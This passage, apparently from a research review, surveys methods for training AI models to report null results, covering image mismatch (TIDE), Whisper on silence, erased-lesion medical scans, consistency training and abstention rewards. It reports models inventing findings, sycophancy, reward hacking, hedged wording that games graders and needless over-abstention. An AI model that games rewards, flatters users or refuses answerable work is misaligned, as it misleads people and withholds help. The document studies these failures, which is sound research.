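H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. When I is small, training barely separates the two models. How much the image helps varies widely between subjects. In a test of five models, images raised average accuracy by 1 percentage point on difficult medical questions and by 77 points on questions about scanned documents.

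The training data also pair every question with a suitable image, so the loss does not depend on how the model responds to a blank or wrong one. One possibility is that the model then averages over the images that usually accompany the question:

p(answer | question, no image) = average of p(answer | question, image) over likely images

The model would answer as if it had seen a typical image for that question. Since people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, this could explain why Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed so many diseases when the images were missing. The training data does have this gap, but the explanation also assumes that the model averages over the images it was trained on.

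### How TIDE works

TIDE has two stages. The first trains the model to match each question to the right image out of five candidates. It adjusts only the projector, which converts image data into a form the language model can use.

In the second stage, the model sees each of 3,000 questions four times, with a different image each time:

- the correct image, where the target is the ordinary answer
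- a black image, where the target is to say that the image is blank
- a wrong image from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray
- a wrong image from another domain, such as a whiteboard for a question about a CT scan

For both wrong images, the target is to say that the image doesn't show what the question asks about. The loss gives the four cases equal weight:

loss = −¼ [log p(answer | correct image) + log p(decline | blank) + log p(decline | wrong, same domain) + log p(decline | wrong, other domain)]

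The researchers applied this recipe to ten models, some with several random seeds, for a total of 15 configurations. They tested each on 1,000 new questions with all four kinds of image. An answer to a blank or wrong image counted as a mirage unless it acknowledged the problem or described what a wrong image really showed. Mirage rates fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The true rates are probably lower, because in a check against human labels, only about 60% of the answers the AI judge called mirages were mirages.

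### Fewer mirages, more refusals

The next table shows the average of four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last two columns give d', the measure of discrimination, counting an answer to a suitable image as a hit and a mirage as a false claim. The model answered 97.4% of questions with suitable images before training and 85.2% afterwards.

| Image | Mirages before | Mirages after | d' before | d' after |
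|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Wrong, other domain | 23.7% | 3.5% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Wrong, same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Training greatly improved how well the model recognised blank images. For wrong images from the same domain, mirages fell by 13 percentage points, but needless refusals of suitable images rose by 12 points, so the model seems no better at telling the two apart. The d' values for this comparison are rough, partly because the untrained model could avoid a mirage without declining, by describing the wrong image. Models that produced more mirages before training improved more. On 288 questions not used in earlier development, Idefics3-8B's mirage rate fell from 86.3% to 8.9%, and it declined only 6.2% of suitable images.

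The four Qwen runs differed only in their random seed, but their rates of false abstention, the share of suitable images that the model declines, ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. The runs with the fewest mirages declined the most suitable images. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, produced mirages only 2.9% of the time but declined 44.3% of suitable images. The researchers could adjust how often a model declined after training by making the first word of a refusal more or less likely. When two of the Qwen runs were adjusted to decline equally often, the gap between their mirage rates fell from 8.1 percentage points to at most 2.7, so the runs had differed mainly in how readily they declined.

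Suppose 10 of 1,000 uploads to a clinic contain the wrong image. At the average rates, TIDE would raise the number of suitable images the model declines from 26 to 147. It would prevent one mirage if the wrong images were of the same kind as the right ones, and about seven if they were blank. The high share of refusals in TIDE's training examples, three quarters, does not seem to explain the excess, because the researchers found the results stable when they varied the proportions.

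An external filter, like the CLIP-based detector described earlier, can also reduce mirages. On Qwen, one such filter reached the same 6.0% mirage rate as TIDE with slightly fewer needless refusals (25.8% against 29.2%). But TIDE correctly answered more questions about suitable images (45% against 38%), because a filter can only discard answers, not improve them. Filters were also less effective on models that initially produced more mirages.

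### Which training examples mattered

The researchers then retrained Qwen with different sets of examples, using only the second stage.

| Training examples | All mirages | Mirages, wrong image from same domain | Suitable images declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
| Suitable images only | 96.4% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Suitable and blank images | 61.1% | 91.6% | 0% |
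| All four kinds | 6.1% | 17.0% | 22.2% |
| All four, wrong images chosen at random | 5.8% | 16.2% | 24.0% |
| Generic refusals | 77.3% | 72.0% | 0.4% |
| Questions about absent objects | 73.9% | 73.2% | 1.4% |

Training on suitable images alone made the problem much worse. This may be partly because the training answers were only a few words long, which left no room for a warning. Simply telling the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate to 89.9%.

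For the generic refusals, the researchers paired the same refusal sentence with unanswerable text questions about suitable images. The model learned to refuse those questions, but not to check whether the image was the right one. Training on blank images eliminated mirages on blank images but did not reduce them on wrong images. Carefully chosen wrong images worked no better than random ones, so the training worked because the correct response depended on the image.

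These results support the second part of the theory, that models answer blank and wrong images because training never covers them. They do not support the first stage. The researchers prove that a model that ignores images cannot be optimal under a loss based on the following quantity:

advantage of an image = log p(answer | question, image) − log p(answer | question, no image)

The loss is lower when the model gives the correct image a larger advantage than the wrong ones. A model that ignores images gives all of them the same advantage, so it can always lower its loss by using them. But the first stage, as implemented, measures the similarity between a question and an image without using the answer, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Used alone, this stage raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

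In a side experiment, the researchers trained the model with the loss from the proof. Mirages fell only from 75.9% to 71.8% on a stricter measure. The "no image" term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out and this loss still doesn't train the model's response to a blank image. In a preliminary study, the second stage alone worked as well as both stages together.

TIDE teaches a model to abstain when an image is unsuitable, but not to report that a suitable image shows nothing abnormal. It treats a normal X-ray as suitable, as an external filter would, so the model may still invent a disease. The two skills also seem to be separate. Training on absent objects did not stop mirages (last row of the table), and TIDE made no clear difference on HallusionBench, which tests whether models rely on what a suitable image shows (56.7% correct, against 56.2% before).

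### Absent objects

To teach a model to report absence, developers need inputs that lack the pattern, and the simplest are ordinary photographs paired with questions about missing objects. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) describes a method that finds objects a model has wrongly reported, then trains it to answer "No, there is no {object} in the image." This raised MiniGPT-4, an early open model, from 67% to 92% accuracy on questions about whether an object was present. Training instead on LRV-Instruction, the general set of absent-object questions that failed to stop mirages in the TIDE study, raised accuracy to 83%. Targeting a model's own errors therefore seems to help, although accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer false claims.

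*THRONE* (2024) adds a list of present and absent objects to each training answer. It favours absent objects that often appear with the present ones, such as a fork when a knife is present. Models invent these objects most often, and training on them should make a model less likely to assume that one object is there because the other is.

### Silence and speech

Speech recognition is a clear test of training on empty inputs, because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is blank. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, gave 8,732 recordings of city noise to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which wrote text for 99.97% of them. They then trained it on 105 hours of noise and music with blank transcripts. When they adjusted the whole decoder, the part that writes the text, Whisper wrote text for only 0.01% of the noise recordings, but its error rate on real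 speech rose to 100%.

Adjusting only the three attention heads (small components of the decoder) that contributed most to the invented text worked far better. Whisper then wrote something for 15.5% of the noise recordings, and its error rate on clear English speech rose only slightly, from 2.12% to 2.19%. However, the researchers used the same noise recordings to choose the heads, so the improvement may be smaller on other noise.

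Another solution is to include examples that require the opposite answer. Whisper tends to invent stock phrases such as "thank you for watching". Zolkepli (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026) had synthetic voices speak thousands of these phrases, so that the training data would include examples of when to transcribe them as well as when to leave them out. Zolkepli trained Whisper twice with each of 33 combinations of settings, once with these recordings and once without. The table shows the original model and two of the pairs.

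| Training | Wrote words when nobody spoke | Recovered spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Typical settings, without spoken phrases | 96.4% | 58.9% |
| Typical settings, with spoken phrases | 71.0% | 77.8% |
| Strongest overall result, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% |
| Strongest overall result, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% |

Adding the phrases reduced false words in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved recovery in 32. Every run used the same number of recordings, so the runs with spoken phrases included fewer recordings without speech (about 7,500 instead of 12,300). The model usually produced fewer false words despite training on fewer recordings without speech, which suggests that it had learned to tell speech from noise better.

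The setting that Zolkepli presents as the best is one of the two exceptions. There, adding the phrases raised the rate of false words from 15.0% to 47.8%, though it also made recovery much better. The recovery scores may overstate how well the method works, because the test phrases came from the same synthetic voices as the training phrases. Adding the phrases also changed the overall share of speech in the training data, so we can't tell from the experiment whether these particular phrases were necessary or whether any extra speech would have helped.

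### Normal scans and erased lesions

Medical images allow a closer match between positive and negative examples, because software can erase a lesion and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used such edits to train MedScope-4B, a small model built on Qwen3.5-4B. For each image with a lesion, the training data could include one copy with the lesion painted over and another with a patch of the same shape painted over elsewhere. The right answer is "no" for the first copy and "yes" for the second. The data also included unedited normal images and images too degraded to read.

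The test covered colonoscopy, X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI.

| Model | Correct when a lesion is present | Reported an erased lesion | Reported a finding on a normal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (before training) | 75.8% | 42.0% | 19.4% |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |

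Training reduced false claims on normal images and improved the detection of real lesions. The d' calculated from the first and last columns rose from about 1.6 to 2.5, so the model did not simply become more cautious. This is direct evidence that training can teach a model to make correct null reports on suitable images. Some of the gain may come from general practice with these kinds of scans, since MedScope's training and test images came from the same public datasets.

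The results for erased lesions are harder to interpret, because some of the models' apparent false claims may be correct. Two trainee physicians who did not know which images were edited still saw a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Their readings supported the erasures in colonoscopy, where the leading models still reported about 45% of the erased polyps, compared with 1% for MedScope.

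Adding normal scans alone did not teach the model to answer "no" when a lesion had been erased. After the first training stage, the model trained with the full recipe still reported 13% of erased lesions. That figure was 68% without the edited images, and 74% when Gurram replaced them with enough normal scans to keep the same share of "no" answers. A normal scan comes from a different patient and often differs in many ways from a scan with a lesion, so a model can learn to separate the two without looking for the lesion. This comparison covers only erased lesions, and normal scans may still help a model recognise other normal scans.

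A model trained on images with erased lesions, but not on the control edits, learned to treat editing as a sign that no lesion was present. When an unfamiliar tool altered another part of the image, the model denied 43% of the lesions that were still there. Adding the control edits to training reduced this to between 16% and 23%.

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes a related method that contrasts the real image with a similar-looking one whose correct answer is different. Gurram objects that swapping the whole image changes everything at once, so a new answer doesn't show that the model noticed the lesion.

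Gurram tried 12 other training methods or systems and 270 rules for deciding when to answer. None was reliably better at telling erased lesions from intact ones, and every apparent gain came from a change of threshold. For the decision rules, this follows mathematically, because a rule that sees only the model's outputs cannot separate two groups of images better than those outputs already do.

The equivalent for data analysis would be to train an agent on shuffled tables. Researchers have tested agents on shuffled tables, but apparently no published experiment has trained on them. The medical results suggest making two altered copies of each table that has a real effect. In the first, only the outcome column is shuffled, which removes the effect. In the second, an irrelevant column is shuffled and the effect remains. Without the second copy, the agent could learn to recognise shuffling instead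 of checking for the effect.

### Training a model to ignore a hint

Unlike true negatives, consistency training directly addresses sycophancy by pairing the same question with and without a hint. In an example from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the user says "I like answer A" before asking for 2 + 2, where A is 5 and B is 4. The model is trained to give the same answer it gave without the hint. The researchers generate new target answers for each model, because answers from an older model could teach the new one outdated habits.

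In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions of this method. One matches the model's written answers with and without the hint, two match its internal activity, and one uses rewards. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions. All four made both models less likely to follow a wrong hint. On Gemma, two removed at least three quarters of the hint's effect and the other two removed about half.

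Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, the drop for correct hints was 1.1 to 1.4 times the drop for wrong hints. In the eighth, Llama trained to match its written answers, it was 3.6 times as large, mainly because the training hardly reduced the effect of wrong hints. The training objective encourages models to discount correct hints too, because a model can satisfy it perfectly by ignoring every hint. When Gupta and colleagues made the targets depend on whether the hint was correct, they mostly weakened the protection against wrong hints.

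A model trained this way would be right to ignore a hint that reflects a researcher's unsupported belief, but it would also tend to ignore a doctor's suspicion, which does contain information.

Consistency training also teaches the model to repeat whatever it answers without a hint, including its mistakes. If the model already invents a tumour on a clear scan, it learns to invent the same tumour when a doctor doubts the diagnosis. So its answers without hints need to be good first, which is a reason to train on verified normal cases before adding hints.

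*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that several forms of this training consistently increased sycophancy but reduced reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task. One suggested explanation is that agreeing with the user works the same way everywhere, so training for consistency strengthens it, whereas reward hacking depends on the details of each test. The researchers recommend testing a model's safety again after any consistency training.

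### Does the training carry over?

TIDE carries over well to new kinds of images. The researchers retrained Qwen ten times, each time leaving out one domain, such as chest X-rays or scanned documents. The mirage rate on the omitted domain was always lower than the original model's. It averaged 9.0%, close to the 8.5% for training on all ten domains. On MMStar, a benchmark from other researchers, mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. All of these tests used blank or mismatched images, so they show that the model can recognise a familiar problem in a new kind of image.

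The ability to report that disease was absent carried over less well to images from new sources. Gurram measured how much more often a model denied a lesion, or referred the case to a doctor, when an edit erased the lesion than when it changed another part of the image. After the first training stage, this gap was 74 percentage points on the main test, 62 points on images from other medical centres and 38 points on a further set of new sources.

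MedScope also missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax in that last set. Its first training stage had included only four images with the condition, and later stages had made the model more cautious. After retraining with more pneumothorax patients, it found 53 of 100 new cases, and its other results did not change. A model can therefore learn to report that a disease is absent without learning to recognise it, so its training needs enough positive examples of every finding it may be asked to rule out.

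Consistency training is sensitive to small changes in the hint. It protected the models less well against kinds of hints that were not in the training data, such as a false earlier answer in the conversation. In training, the hint always came before the question. When the hint came at the very end of the prompt instead, the two versions of consistency training that match internal activity removed less than a tenth of its effect.

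None of these experiments tested transfer between different kinds of task, so it is unknown whether a model that has learned to report that an X-ray is normal would be less likely to find an effect in a shuffled data table.

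## Which rewards make a model report a null result?

Developers often finish post-training with reinforcement learning, in which a grader gives each of the model's answers a score, called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. If a lucky guess gets a higher reward than honestly reporting no pattern, the model learns to guess.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that under this scoring a guess can gain a point but never lose one. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses a date, and no chance if it says "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

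They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, then a model with a probability p of being right earns on average p − λ(1 − p) by answering. Answering pays only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The paper's text lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

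Leading models still differ widely in how readily they guess at facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model does not answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from the month before, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. This test measures factual recall, not claims about patterns, and Gemini 4 Argon still had a false-claim rate of 35% on the clinical photographs in *Trick-or-Treat*.

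### A null report needs its own rule

The penalty λ governs the choice between answering and abstaining. A model reading a scan faces a different choice, because "nothing abnormal" is also an answer and can be wrong. Let q be the probability that a pattern is present, F the cost of a false claim and M the cost of a missed pattern. On average, claiming a pattern costs (1 − q)F and reporting none costs qM. The model should claim a pattern only when

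q > F / (F + M)

This is the rule for the animal that hears a rustle in the grass, rewritten as a probability.

Suppose that missing a disease does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold for flagging a scan is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If 100 scans each have a 10% chance of showing the disease, flagging them all causes 90 false alarms on average, which do as much harm as the 10 misses expected from clearing them all. A model is right to flag scans just above this threshold, even though about nine in ten of those flags are wrong. If a false claim instead does nine times as much harm as a miss, as it might for a researcher who would spend a year on a false lead, the threshold is 90%.

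A grader that gives "nothing abnormal" a score of 0, the same as "I don't know", sets the wrong threshold for reporting a disease. The model should then report a disease only when its probability exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of λ = 9, which may be sensible for obscure facts, the model would not report a disease that it considers 80% likely. To get the 10% threshold, the developer would have to set λ to 1/9.

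Abstaining also carries a penalty. If a model loses 1 point for a false alarm, 9 for a miss and 0.5 for referring a scan to a radiologist, it should report nothing abnormal when the probability of disease is below 5.6%, refer the scan when it is between 5.6% and 50%, and report the disease when it is above 50%.

### Unanswerable mathematics

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including a refusal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards.

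The researchers then used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these, and only "I don't know" earned the point on them. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

| Model | Unanswerable problems refused | School problems solved | Competition problems solved |
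|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model did not learn to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Larger shares also reduced accuracy more. At 50%, Llama's average score on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

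The reward still did not penalise wrong answers to solvable problems, so it teaches a model to recognise broken problems but gives it little incentive to express uncertainty about hard ones. Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models learned the limits of their knowledge, partly because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals of unanswerable factual questions rose from 9% to 99%. But the only answerable questions they tested were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual test.

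### Does reasoning training harm abstention?

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and developers often train them with rewards for correct final answers. *AbstentionBench* compared two such models with versions that lacked the reasoning training and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often gave a definite answer even when their chain of thought had expressed uncertainty. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* also tested one model, Tülu 3, after each stage of its post-training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded correct answers. This is stronger evidence about rewards than the first comparison, because separately released models can differ in many other ways.

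A 2026 follow-up, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues), found the same problem in newer open models. It compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions did worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions did better at abstaining. Yet the reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their chain of thought, then kept reasoning.

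The researchers therefore added a penalty for reasoning past the point where the model has worked out whether anything is missing. In several small models, this improved abstention by an average of 14.7% and shortened the chains of thought by 44%, while the models kept their ability to answer. A similar penalty might help a model that keeps trying rules on random numbers until one fits. But it could also make a model stop looking before it finds a faint pattern.

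### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It used GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. The paper also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the model's chance of being right, p, exceeds (1 + a)/2. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results on factual questions that came with retrieved documents.

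| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not applicable | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, same as a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's abstentions broadly matched the incentives. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 should make the model also abstain when its answer has a 50% to 75% chance of being right. It abstained on another 9.7% of questions and lost 6.1 points of right answers, so about 63% of the answers it withheld would have been right. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 increased abstention by 8.6 points but reduced right answers by only 1.1 points, which is a smaller loss than the rule predicts.

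Wei and colleagues conclude that the best reward for abstaining is 0. But they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is what training with that reward optimizes. If each abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 does better, by 51.6 points to 49.2.

*TIAR* (2026) objects that a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining always sets the threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward of 1 − 2p instead, where p is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed. This raises the reward for abstaining on hard questions and lowers it on easy ones, but the threshold stays at 50%, because answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds 1 − 2p only when p is above 50%. The change does double the difference between the two rewards, which may speed up learning.

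### When the model stops answering

The three-way reward can also teach a model to abstain on everything. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scores above the group's average. In one of their runs, the model soon abstained on every question. All its answers then earned the same reward, so it stopped learning.

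Their solution makes the reward depend on whether the model seems to know the answer. Abstaining loses a point if at least one answer in the group is right and gains a point if none is. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed reward. Part of this gain comes from the model answering more often. If right answers added 1 point and wrong answers subtracted 2, the fixed reward would score higher, by 11.9 to 9.3.

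This method would work badly when the question is whether a pattern is present. A model that guessed "yes" or "no" at random would be right at least once in 99.6% of groups of eight guesses, so the reward would nearly always treat the answer as known and penalize abstention.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can stop answering even questions it can answer correctly. If answering all of the training questions would lose points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer. Because the same parts of the model help to decide every case, it answers fewer easy questions too. Once it almost never answers, it is almost never rewarded for answering an easy question. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its original version, but the paper proves that the pull of this penalty fades along with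 the reward's. Meanwhile the average reward rises from below zero to zero, so training appears to be improving the model.

They confirmed this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 questions that it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the rewards for hard questions, the probability stayed at 100%. A larger Qwen model also stopped answering, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps. Both models had to choose with their first word whether to answer or refuse, so models that can word a refusal freely may behave differently. Che and colleagues suggest that other teams avoided the problem because their training questions were easier or came with documents.

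The training method can also cancel the effect of the penalties F and M. GRPO usually rescales rewards so that they have the same spread in every group. Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare, this removes the chosen penalty's effect and moves the threshold to 50%. The same arithmetic applies to a model that must either claim a pattern or report none. On any one scan, these two reports can earn only two different rewards, and after rescaling, a gap of 1 point between them has the same effect as a gap of 9. A developer who chose penalties to set a 10% threshold would therefore be training towards 50%. Subtracting the group's average without rescaling avoids this.

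### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach has the model always answer and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, called the Brier score, is smallest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability p of being right. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

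Some other confidence scores don't work here. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a 0.69 penalty, or −0.19. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this kind of gaming in practice, and poorly designed rewards lowered accuracy mainly on harder questions.

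Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions, after removing some or all of the relevant text from two thirds of them. The next table compares this model with one that they rewarded only for correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column shows how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

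| Questions and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer given higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% |
| Same kind as in training, with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% |
| Six other tests, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Six other tests, with confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |

The confidence reward barely reduced accuracy and gave the model some ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. But on unfamiliar tests, its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

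Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward to fix models that stop answering. The model answers everything during training, and the user applies a threshold to its confidence afterwards. They give correctness twice the weight, because under the reward p² a model gains almost nothing by raising its chance of answering a hard question correctly from 0% to 10%. In their tests, this improved both accuracy and calibration, although they read the confidence from the model's internal activity rather than its text.

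This separation suits null reports. A developer could train a model to state the probability that a scan shows a pneumothorax and penalise it by the squared difference from the truth (1 if the condition is present, 0 if not). The model can't improve its score by deliberately giving a wrong probability, because its answer doesn't change what the scan shows. A screening clinic could then report a pneumothorax when the probability is above 10%, and a researcher only when it is above 90%, without retraining the model.

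None of these experiments rewarded a correct null report about a scan or a dataset. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to diagnosis. It trained models on medical exam questions with an adjustable reward for "I don't know", but this rewards declining to answer, not reporting that a pattern is absent. For data analysis, a developer could use simulated datasets, where the correct report is known. Penalizing every false claim would then discourage p-hacking even if the agent's report hid how many analyses it had tried.

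### How a model can earn the reward without the skill

When 95% of training scans are normal, a model can earn 95% of the points for accuracy by never reporting a disease. Penalizing a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm does not remove the problem. Over 100 scans, always reporting nothing then loses 45 points and always reporting disease loses 95, so a model that cannot yet read scans still does better by always reporting nothing. Scoring the model's probabilities by squared error has a similar weakness. A model that always gives a 5% probability of disease has an average squared error of only 0.0475, so it can gain little by examining the scans. With equal numbers of normal and abnormal scans, the best constant answer has an error of 0.25, so the model can gain much more by examining them, but the developer would then have to adjust its probabilities for clinics where disease is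 rarer.

Training a model to abstain can make it withhold many correct answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that developers had fine-tuned to abstain. The smaller one abstained correctly on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions on which the fine-tuned model abstained.

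Vague wording can also help a model avoid a penalty. If a model writes that "a small nodule cannot be excluded", a lenient grader might count this as a correct finding when there is a nodule and as an abstention when there isn't. The sentence can then earn a point but never lose one, which rewards the model for writing it about every scan. The AI judge in *AbstentionBench*, for example, counts expressions of uncertainty and caveats as abstention. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can check, because their guarantees weaken as a judge gives more credit to hedged text. Requiring the model to choose "finding", "no finding" or "cannot tell" would prevent this, provided the grader also checks that the written report agrees with the choice.

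Strict graders cause the opposite problem, too much abstention. When Wei and colleagues replaced their AI grader with a simple rule-based one, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The rules probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so answering earned less reward on average than abstaining. A grader of scan reports that accepted only some names for a disease could likewise teach a model to stop reporting it.

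When the reward comes from human preferences, raters may favour a long, confident report of a finding over a short report that a scan is normal, especially if they can't check the scan themselves. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that preference rewards favour confident answers whether or not they are right, but it does not measure how raters judge null reports. Written marking schemes can have the same bias. Kalai and colleagues note that under WildBench's rubric, the only one in their review that gave partial credit, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented facts.

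Finally, a model may learn to recognise the empty inputs from superficial cues. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models fine-tuned to decline unanswerable questions about a robot's surroundings. The models gave the same answer to a question whatever the scene showed. Simple classifiers that read only the question did equally well, because words such as "who" and "design" appeared more often in the unanswerable questions. A model could similarly earn a reward for null reports by spotting signs of shuffling or editing, so training also needs control inputs that have been edited but still contain the pattern.
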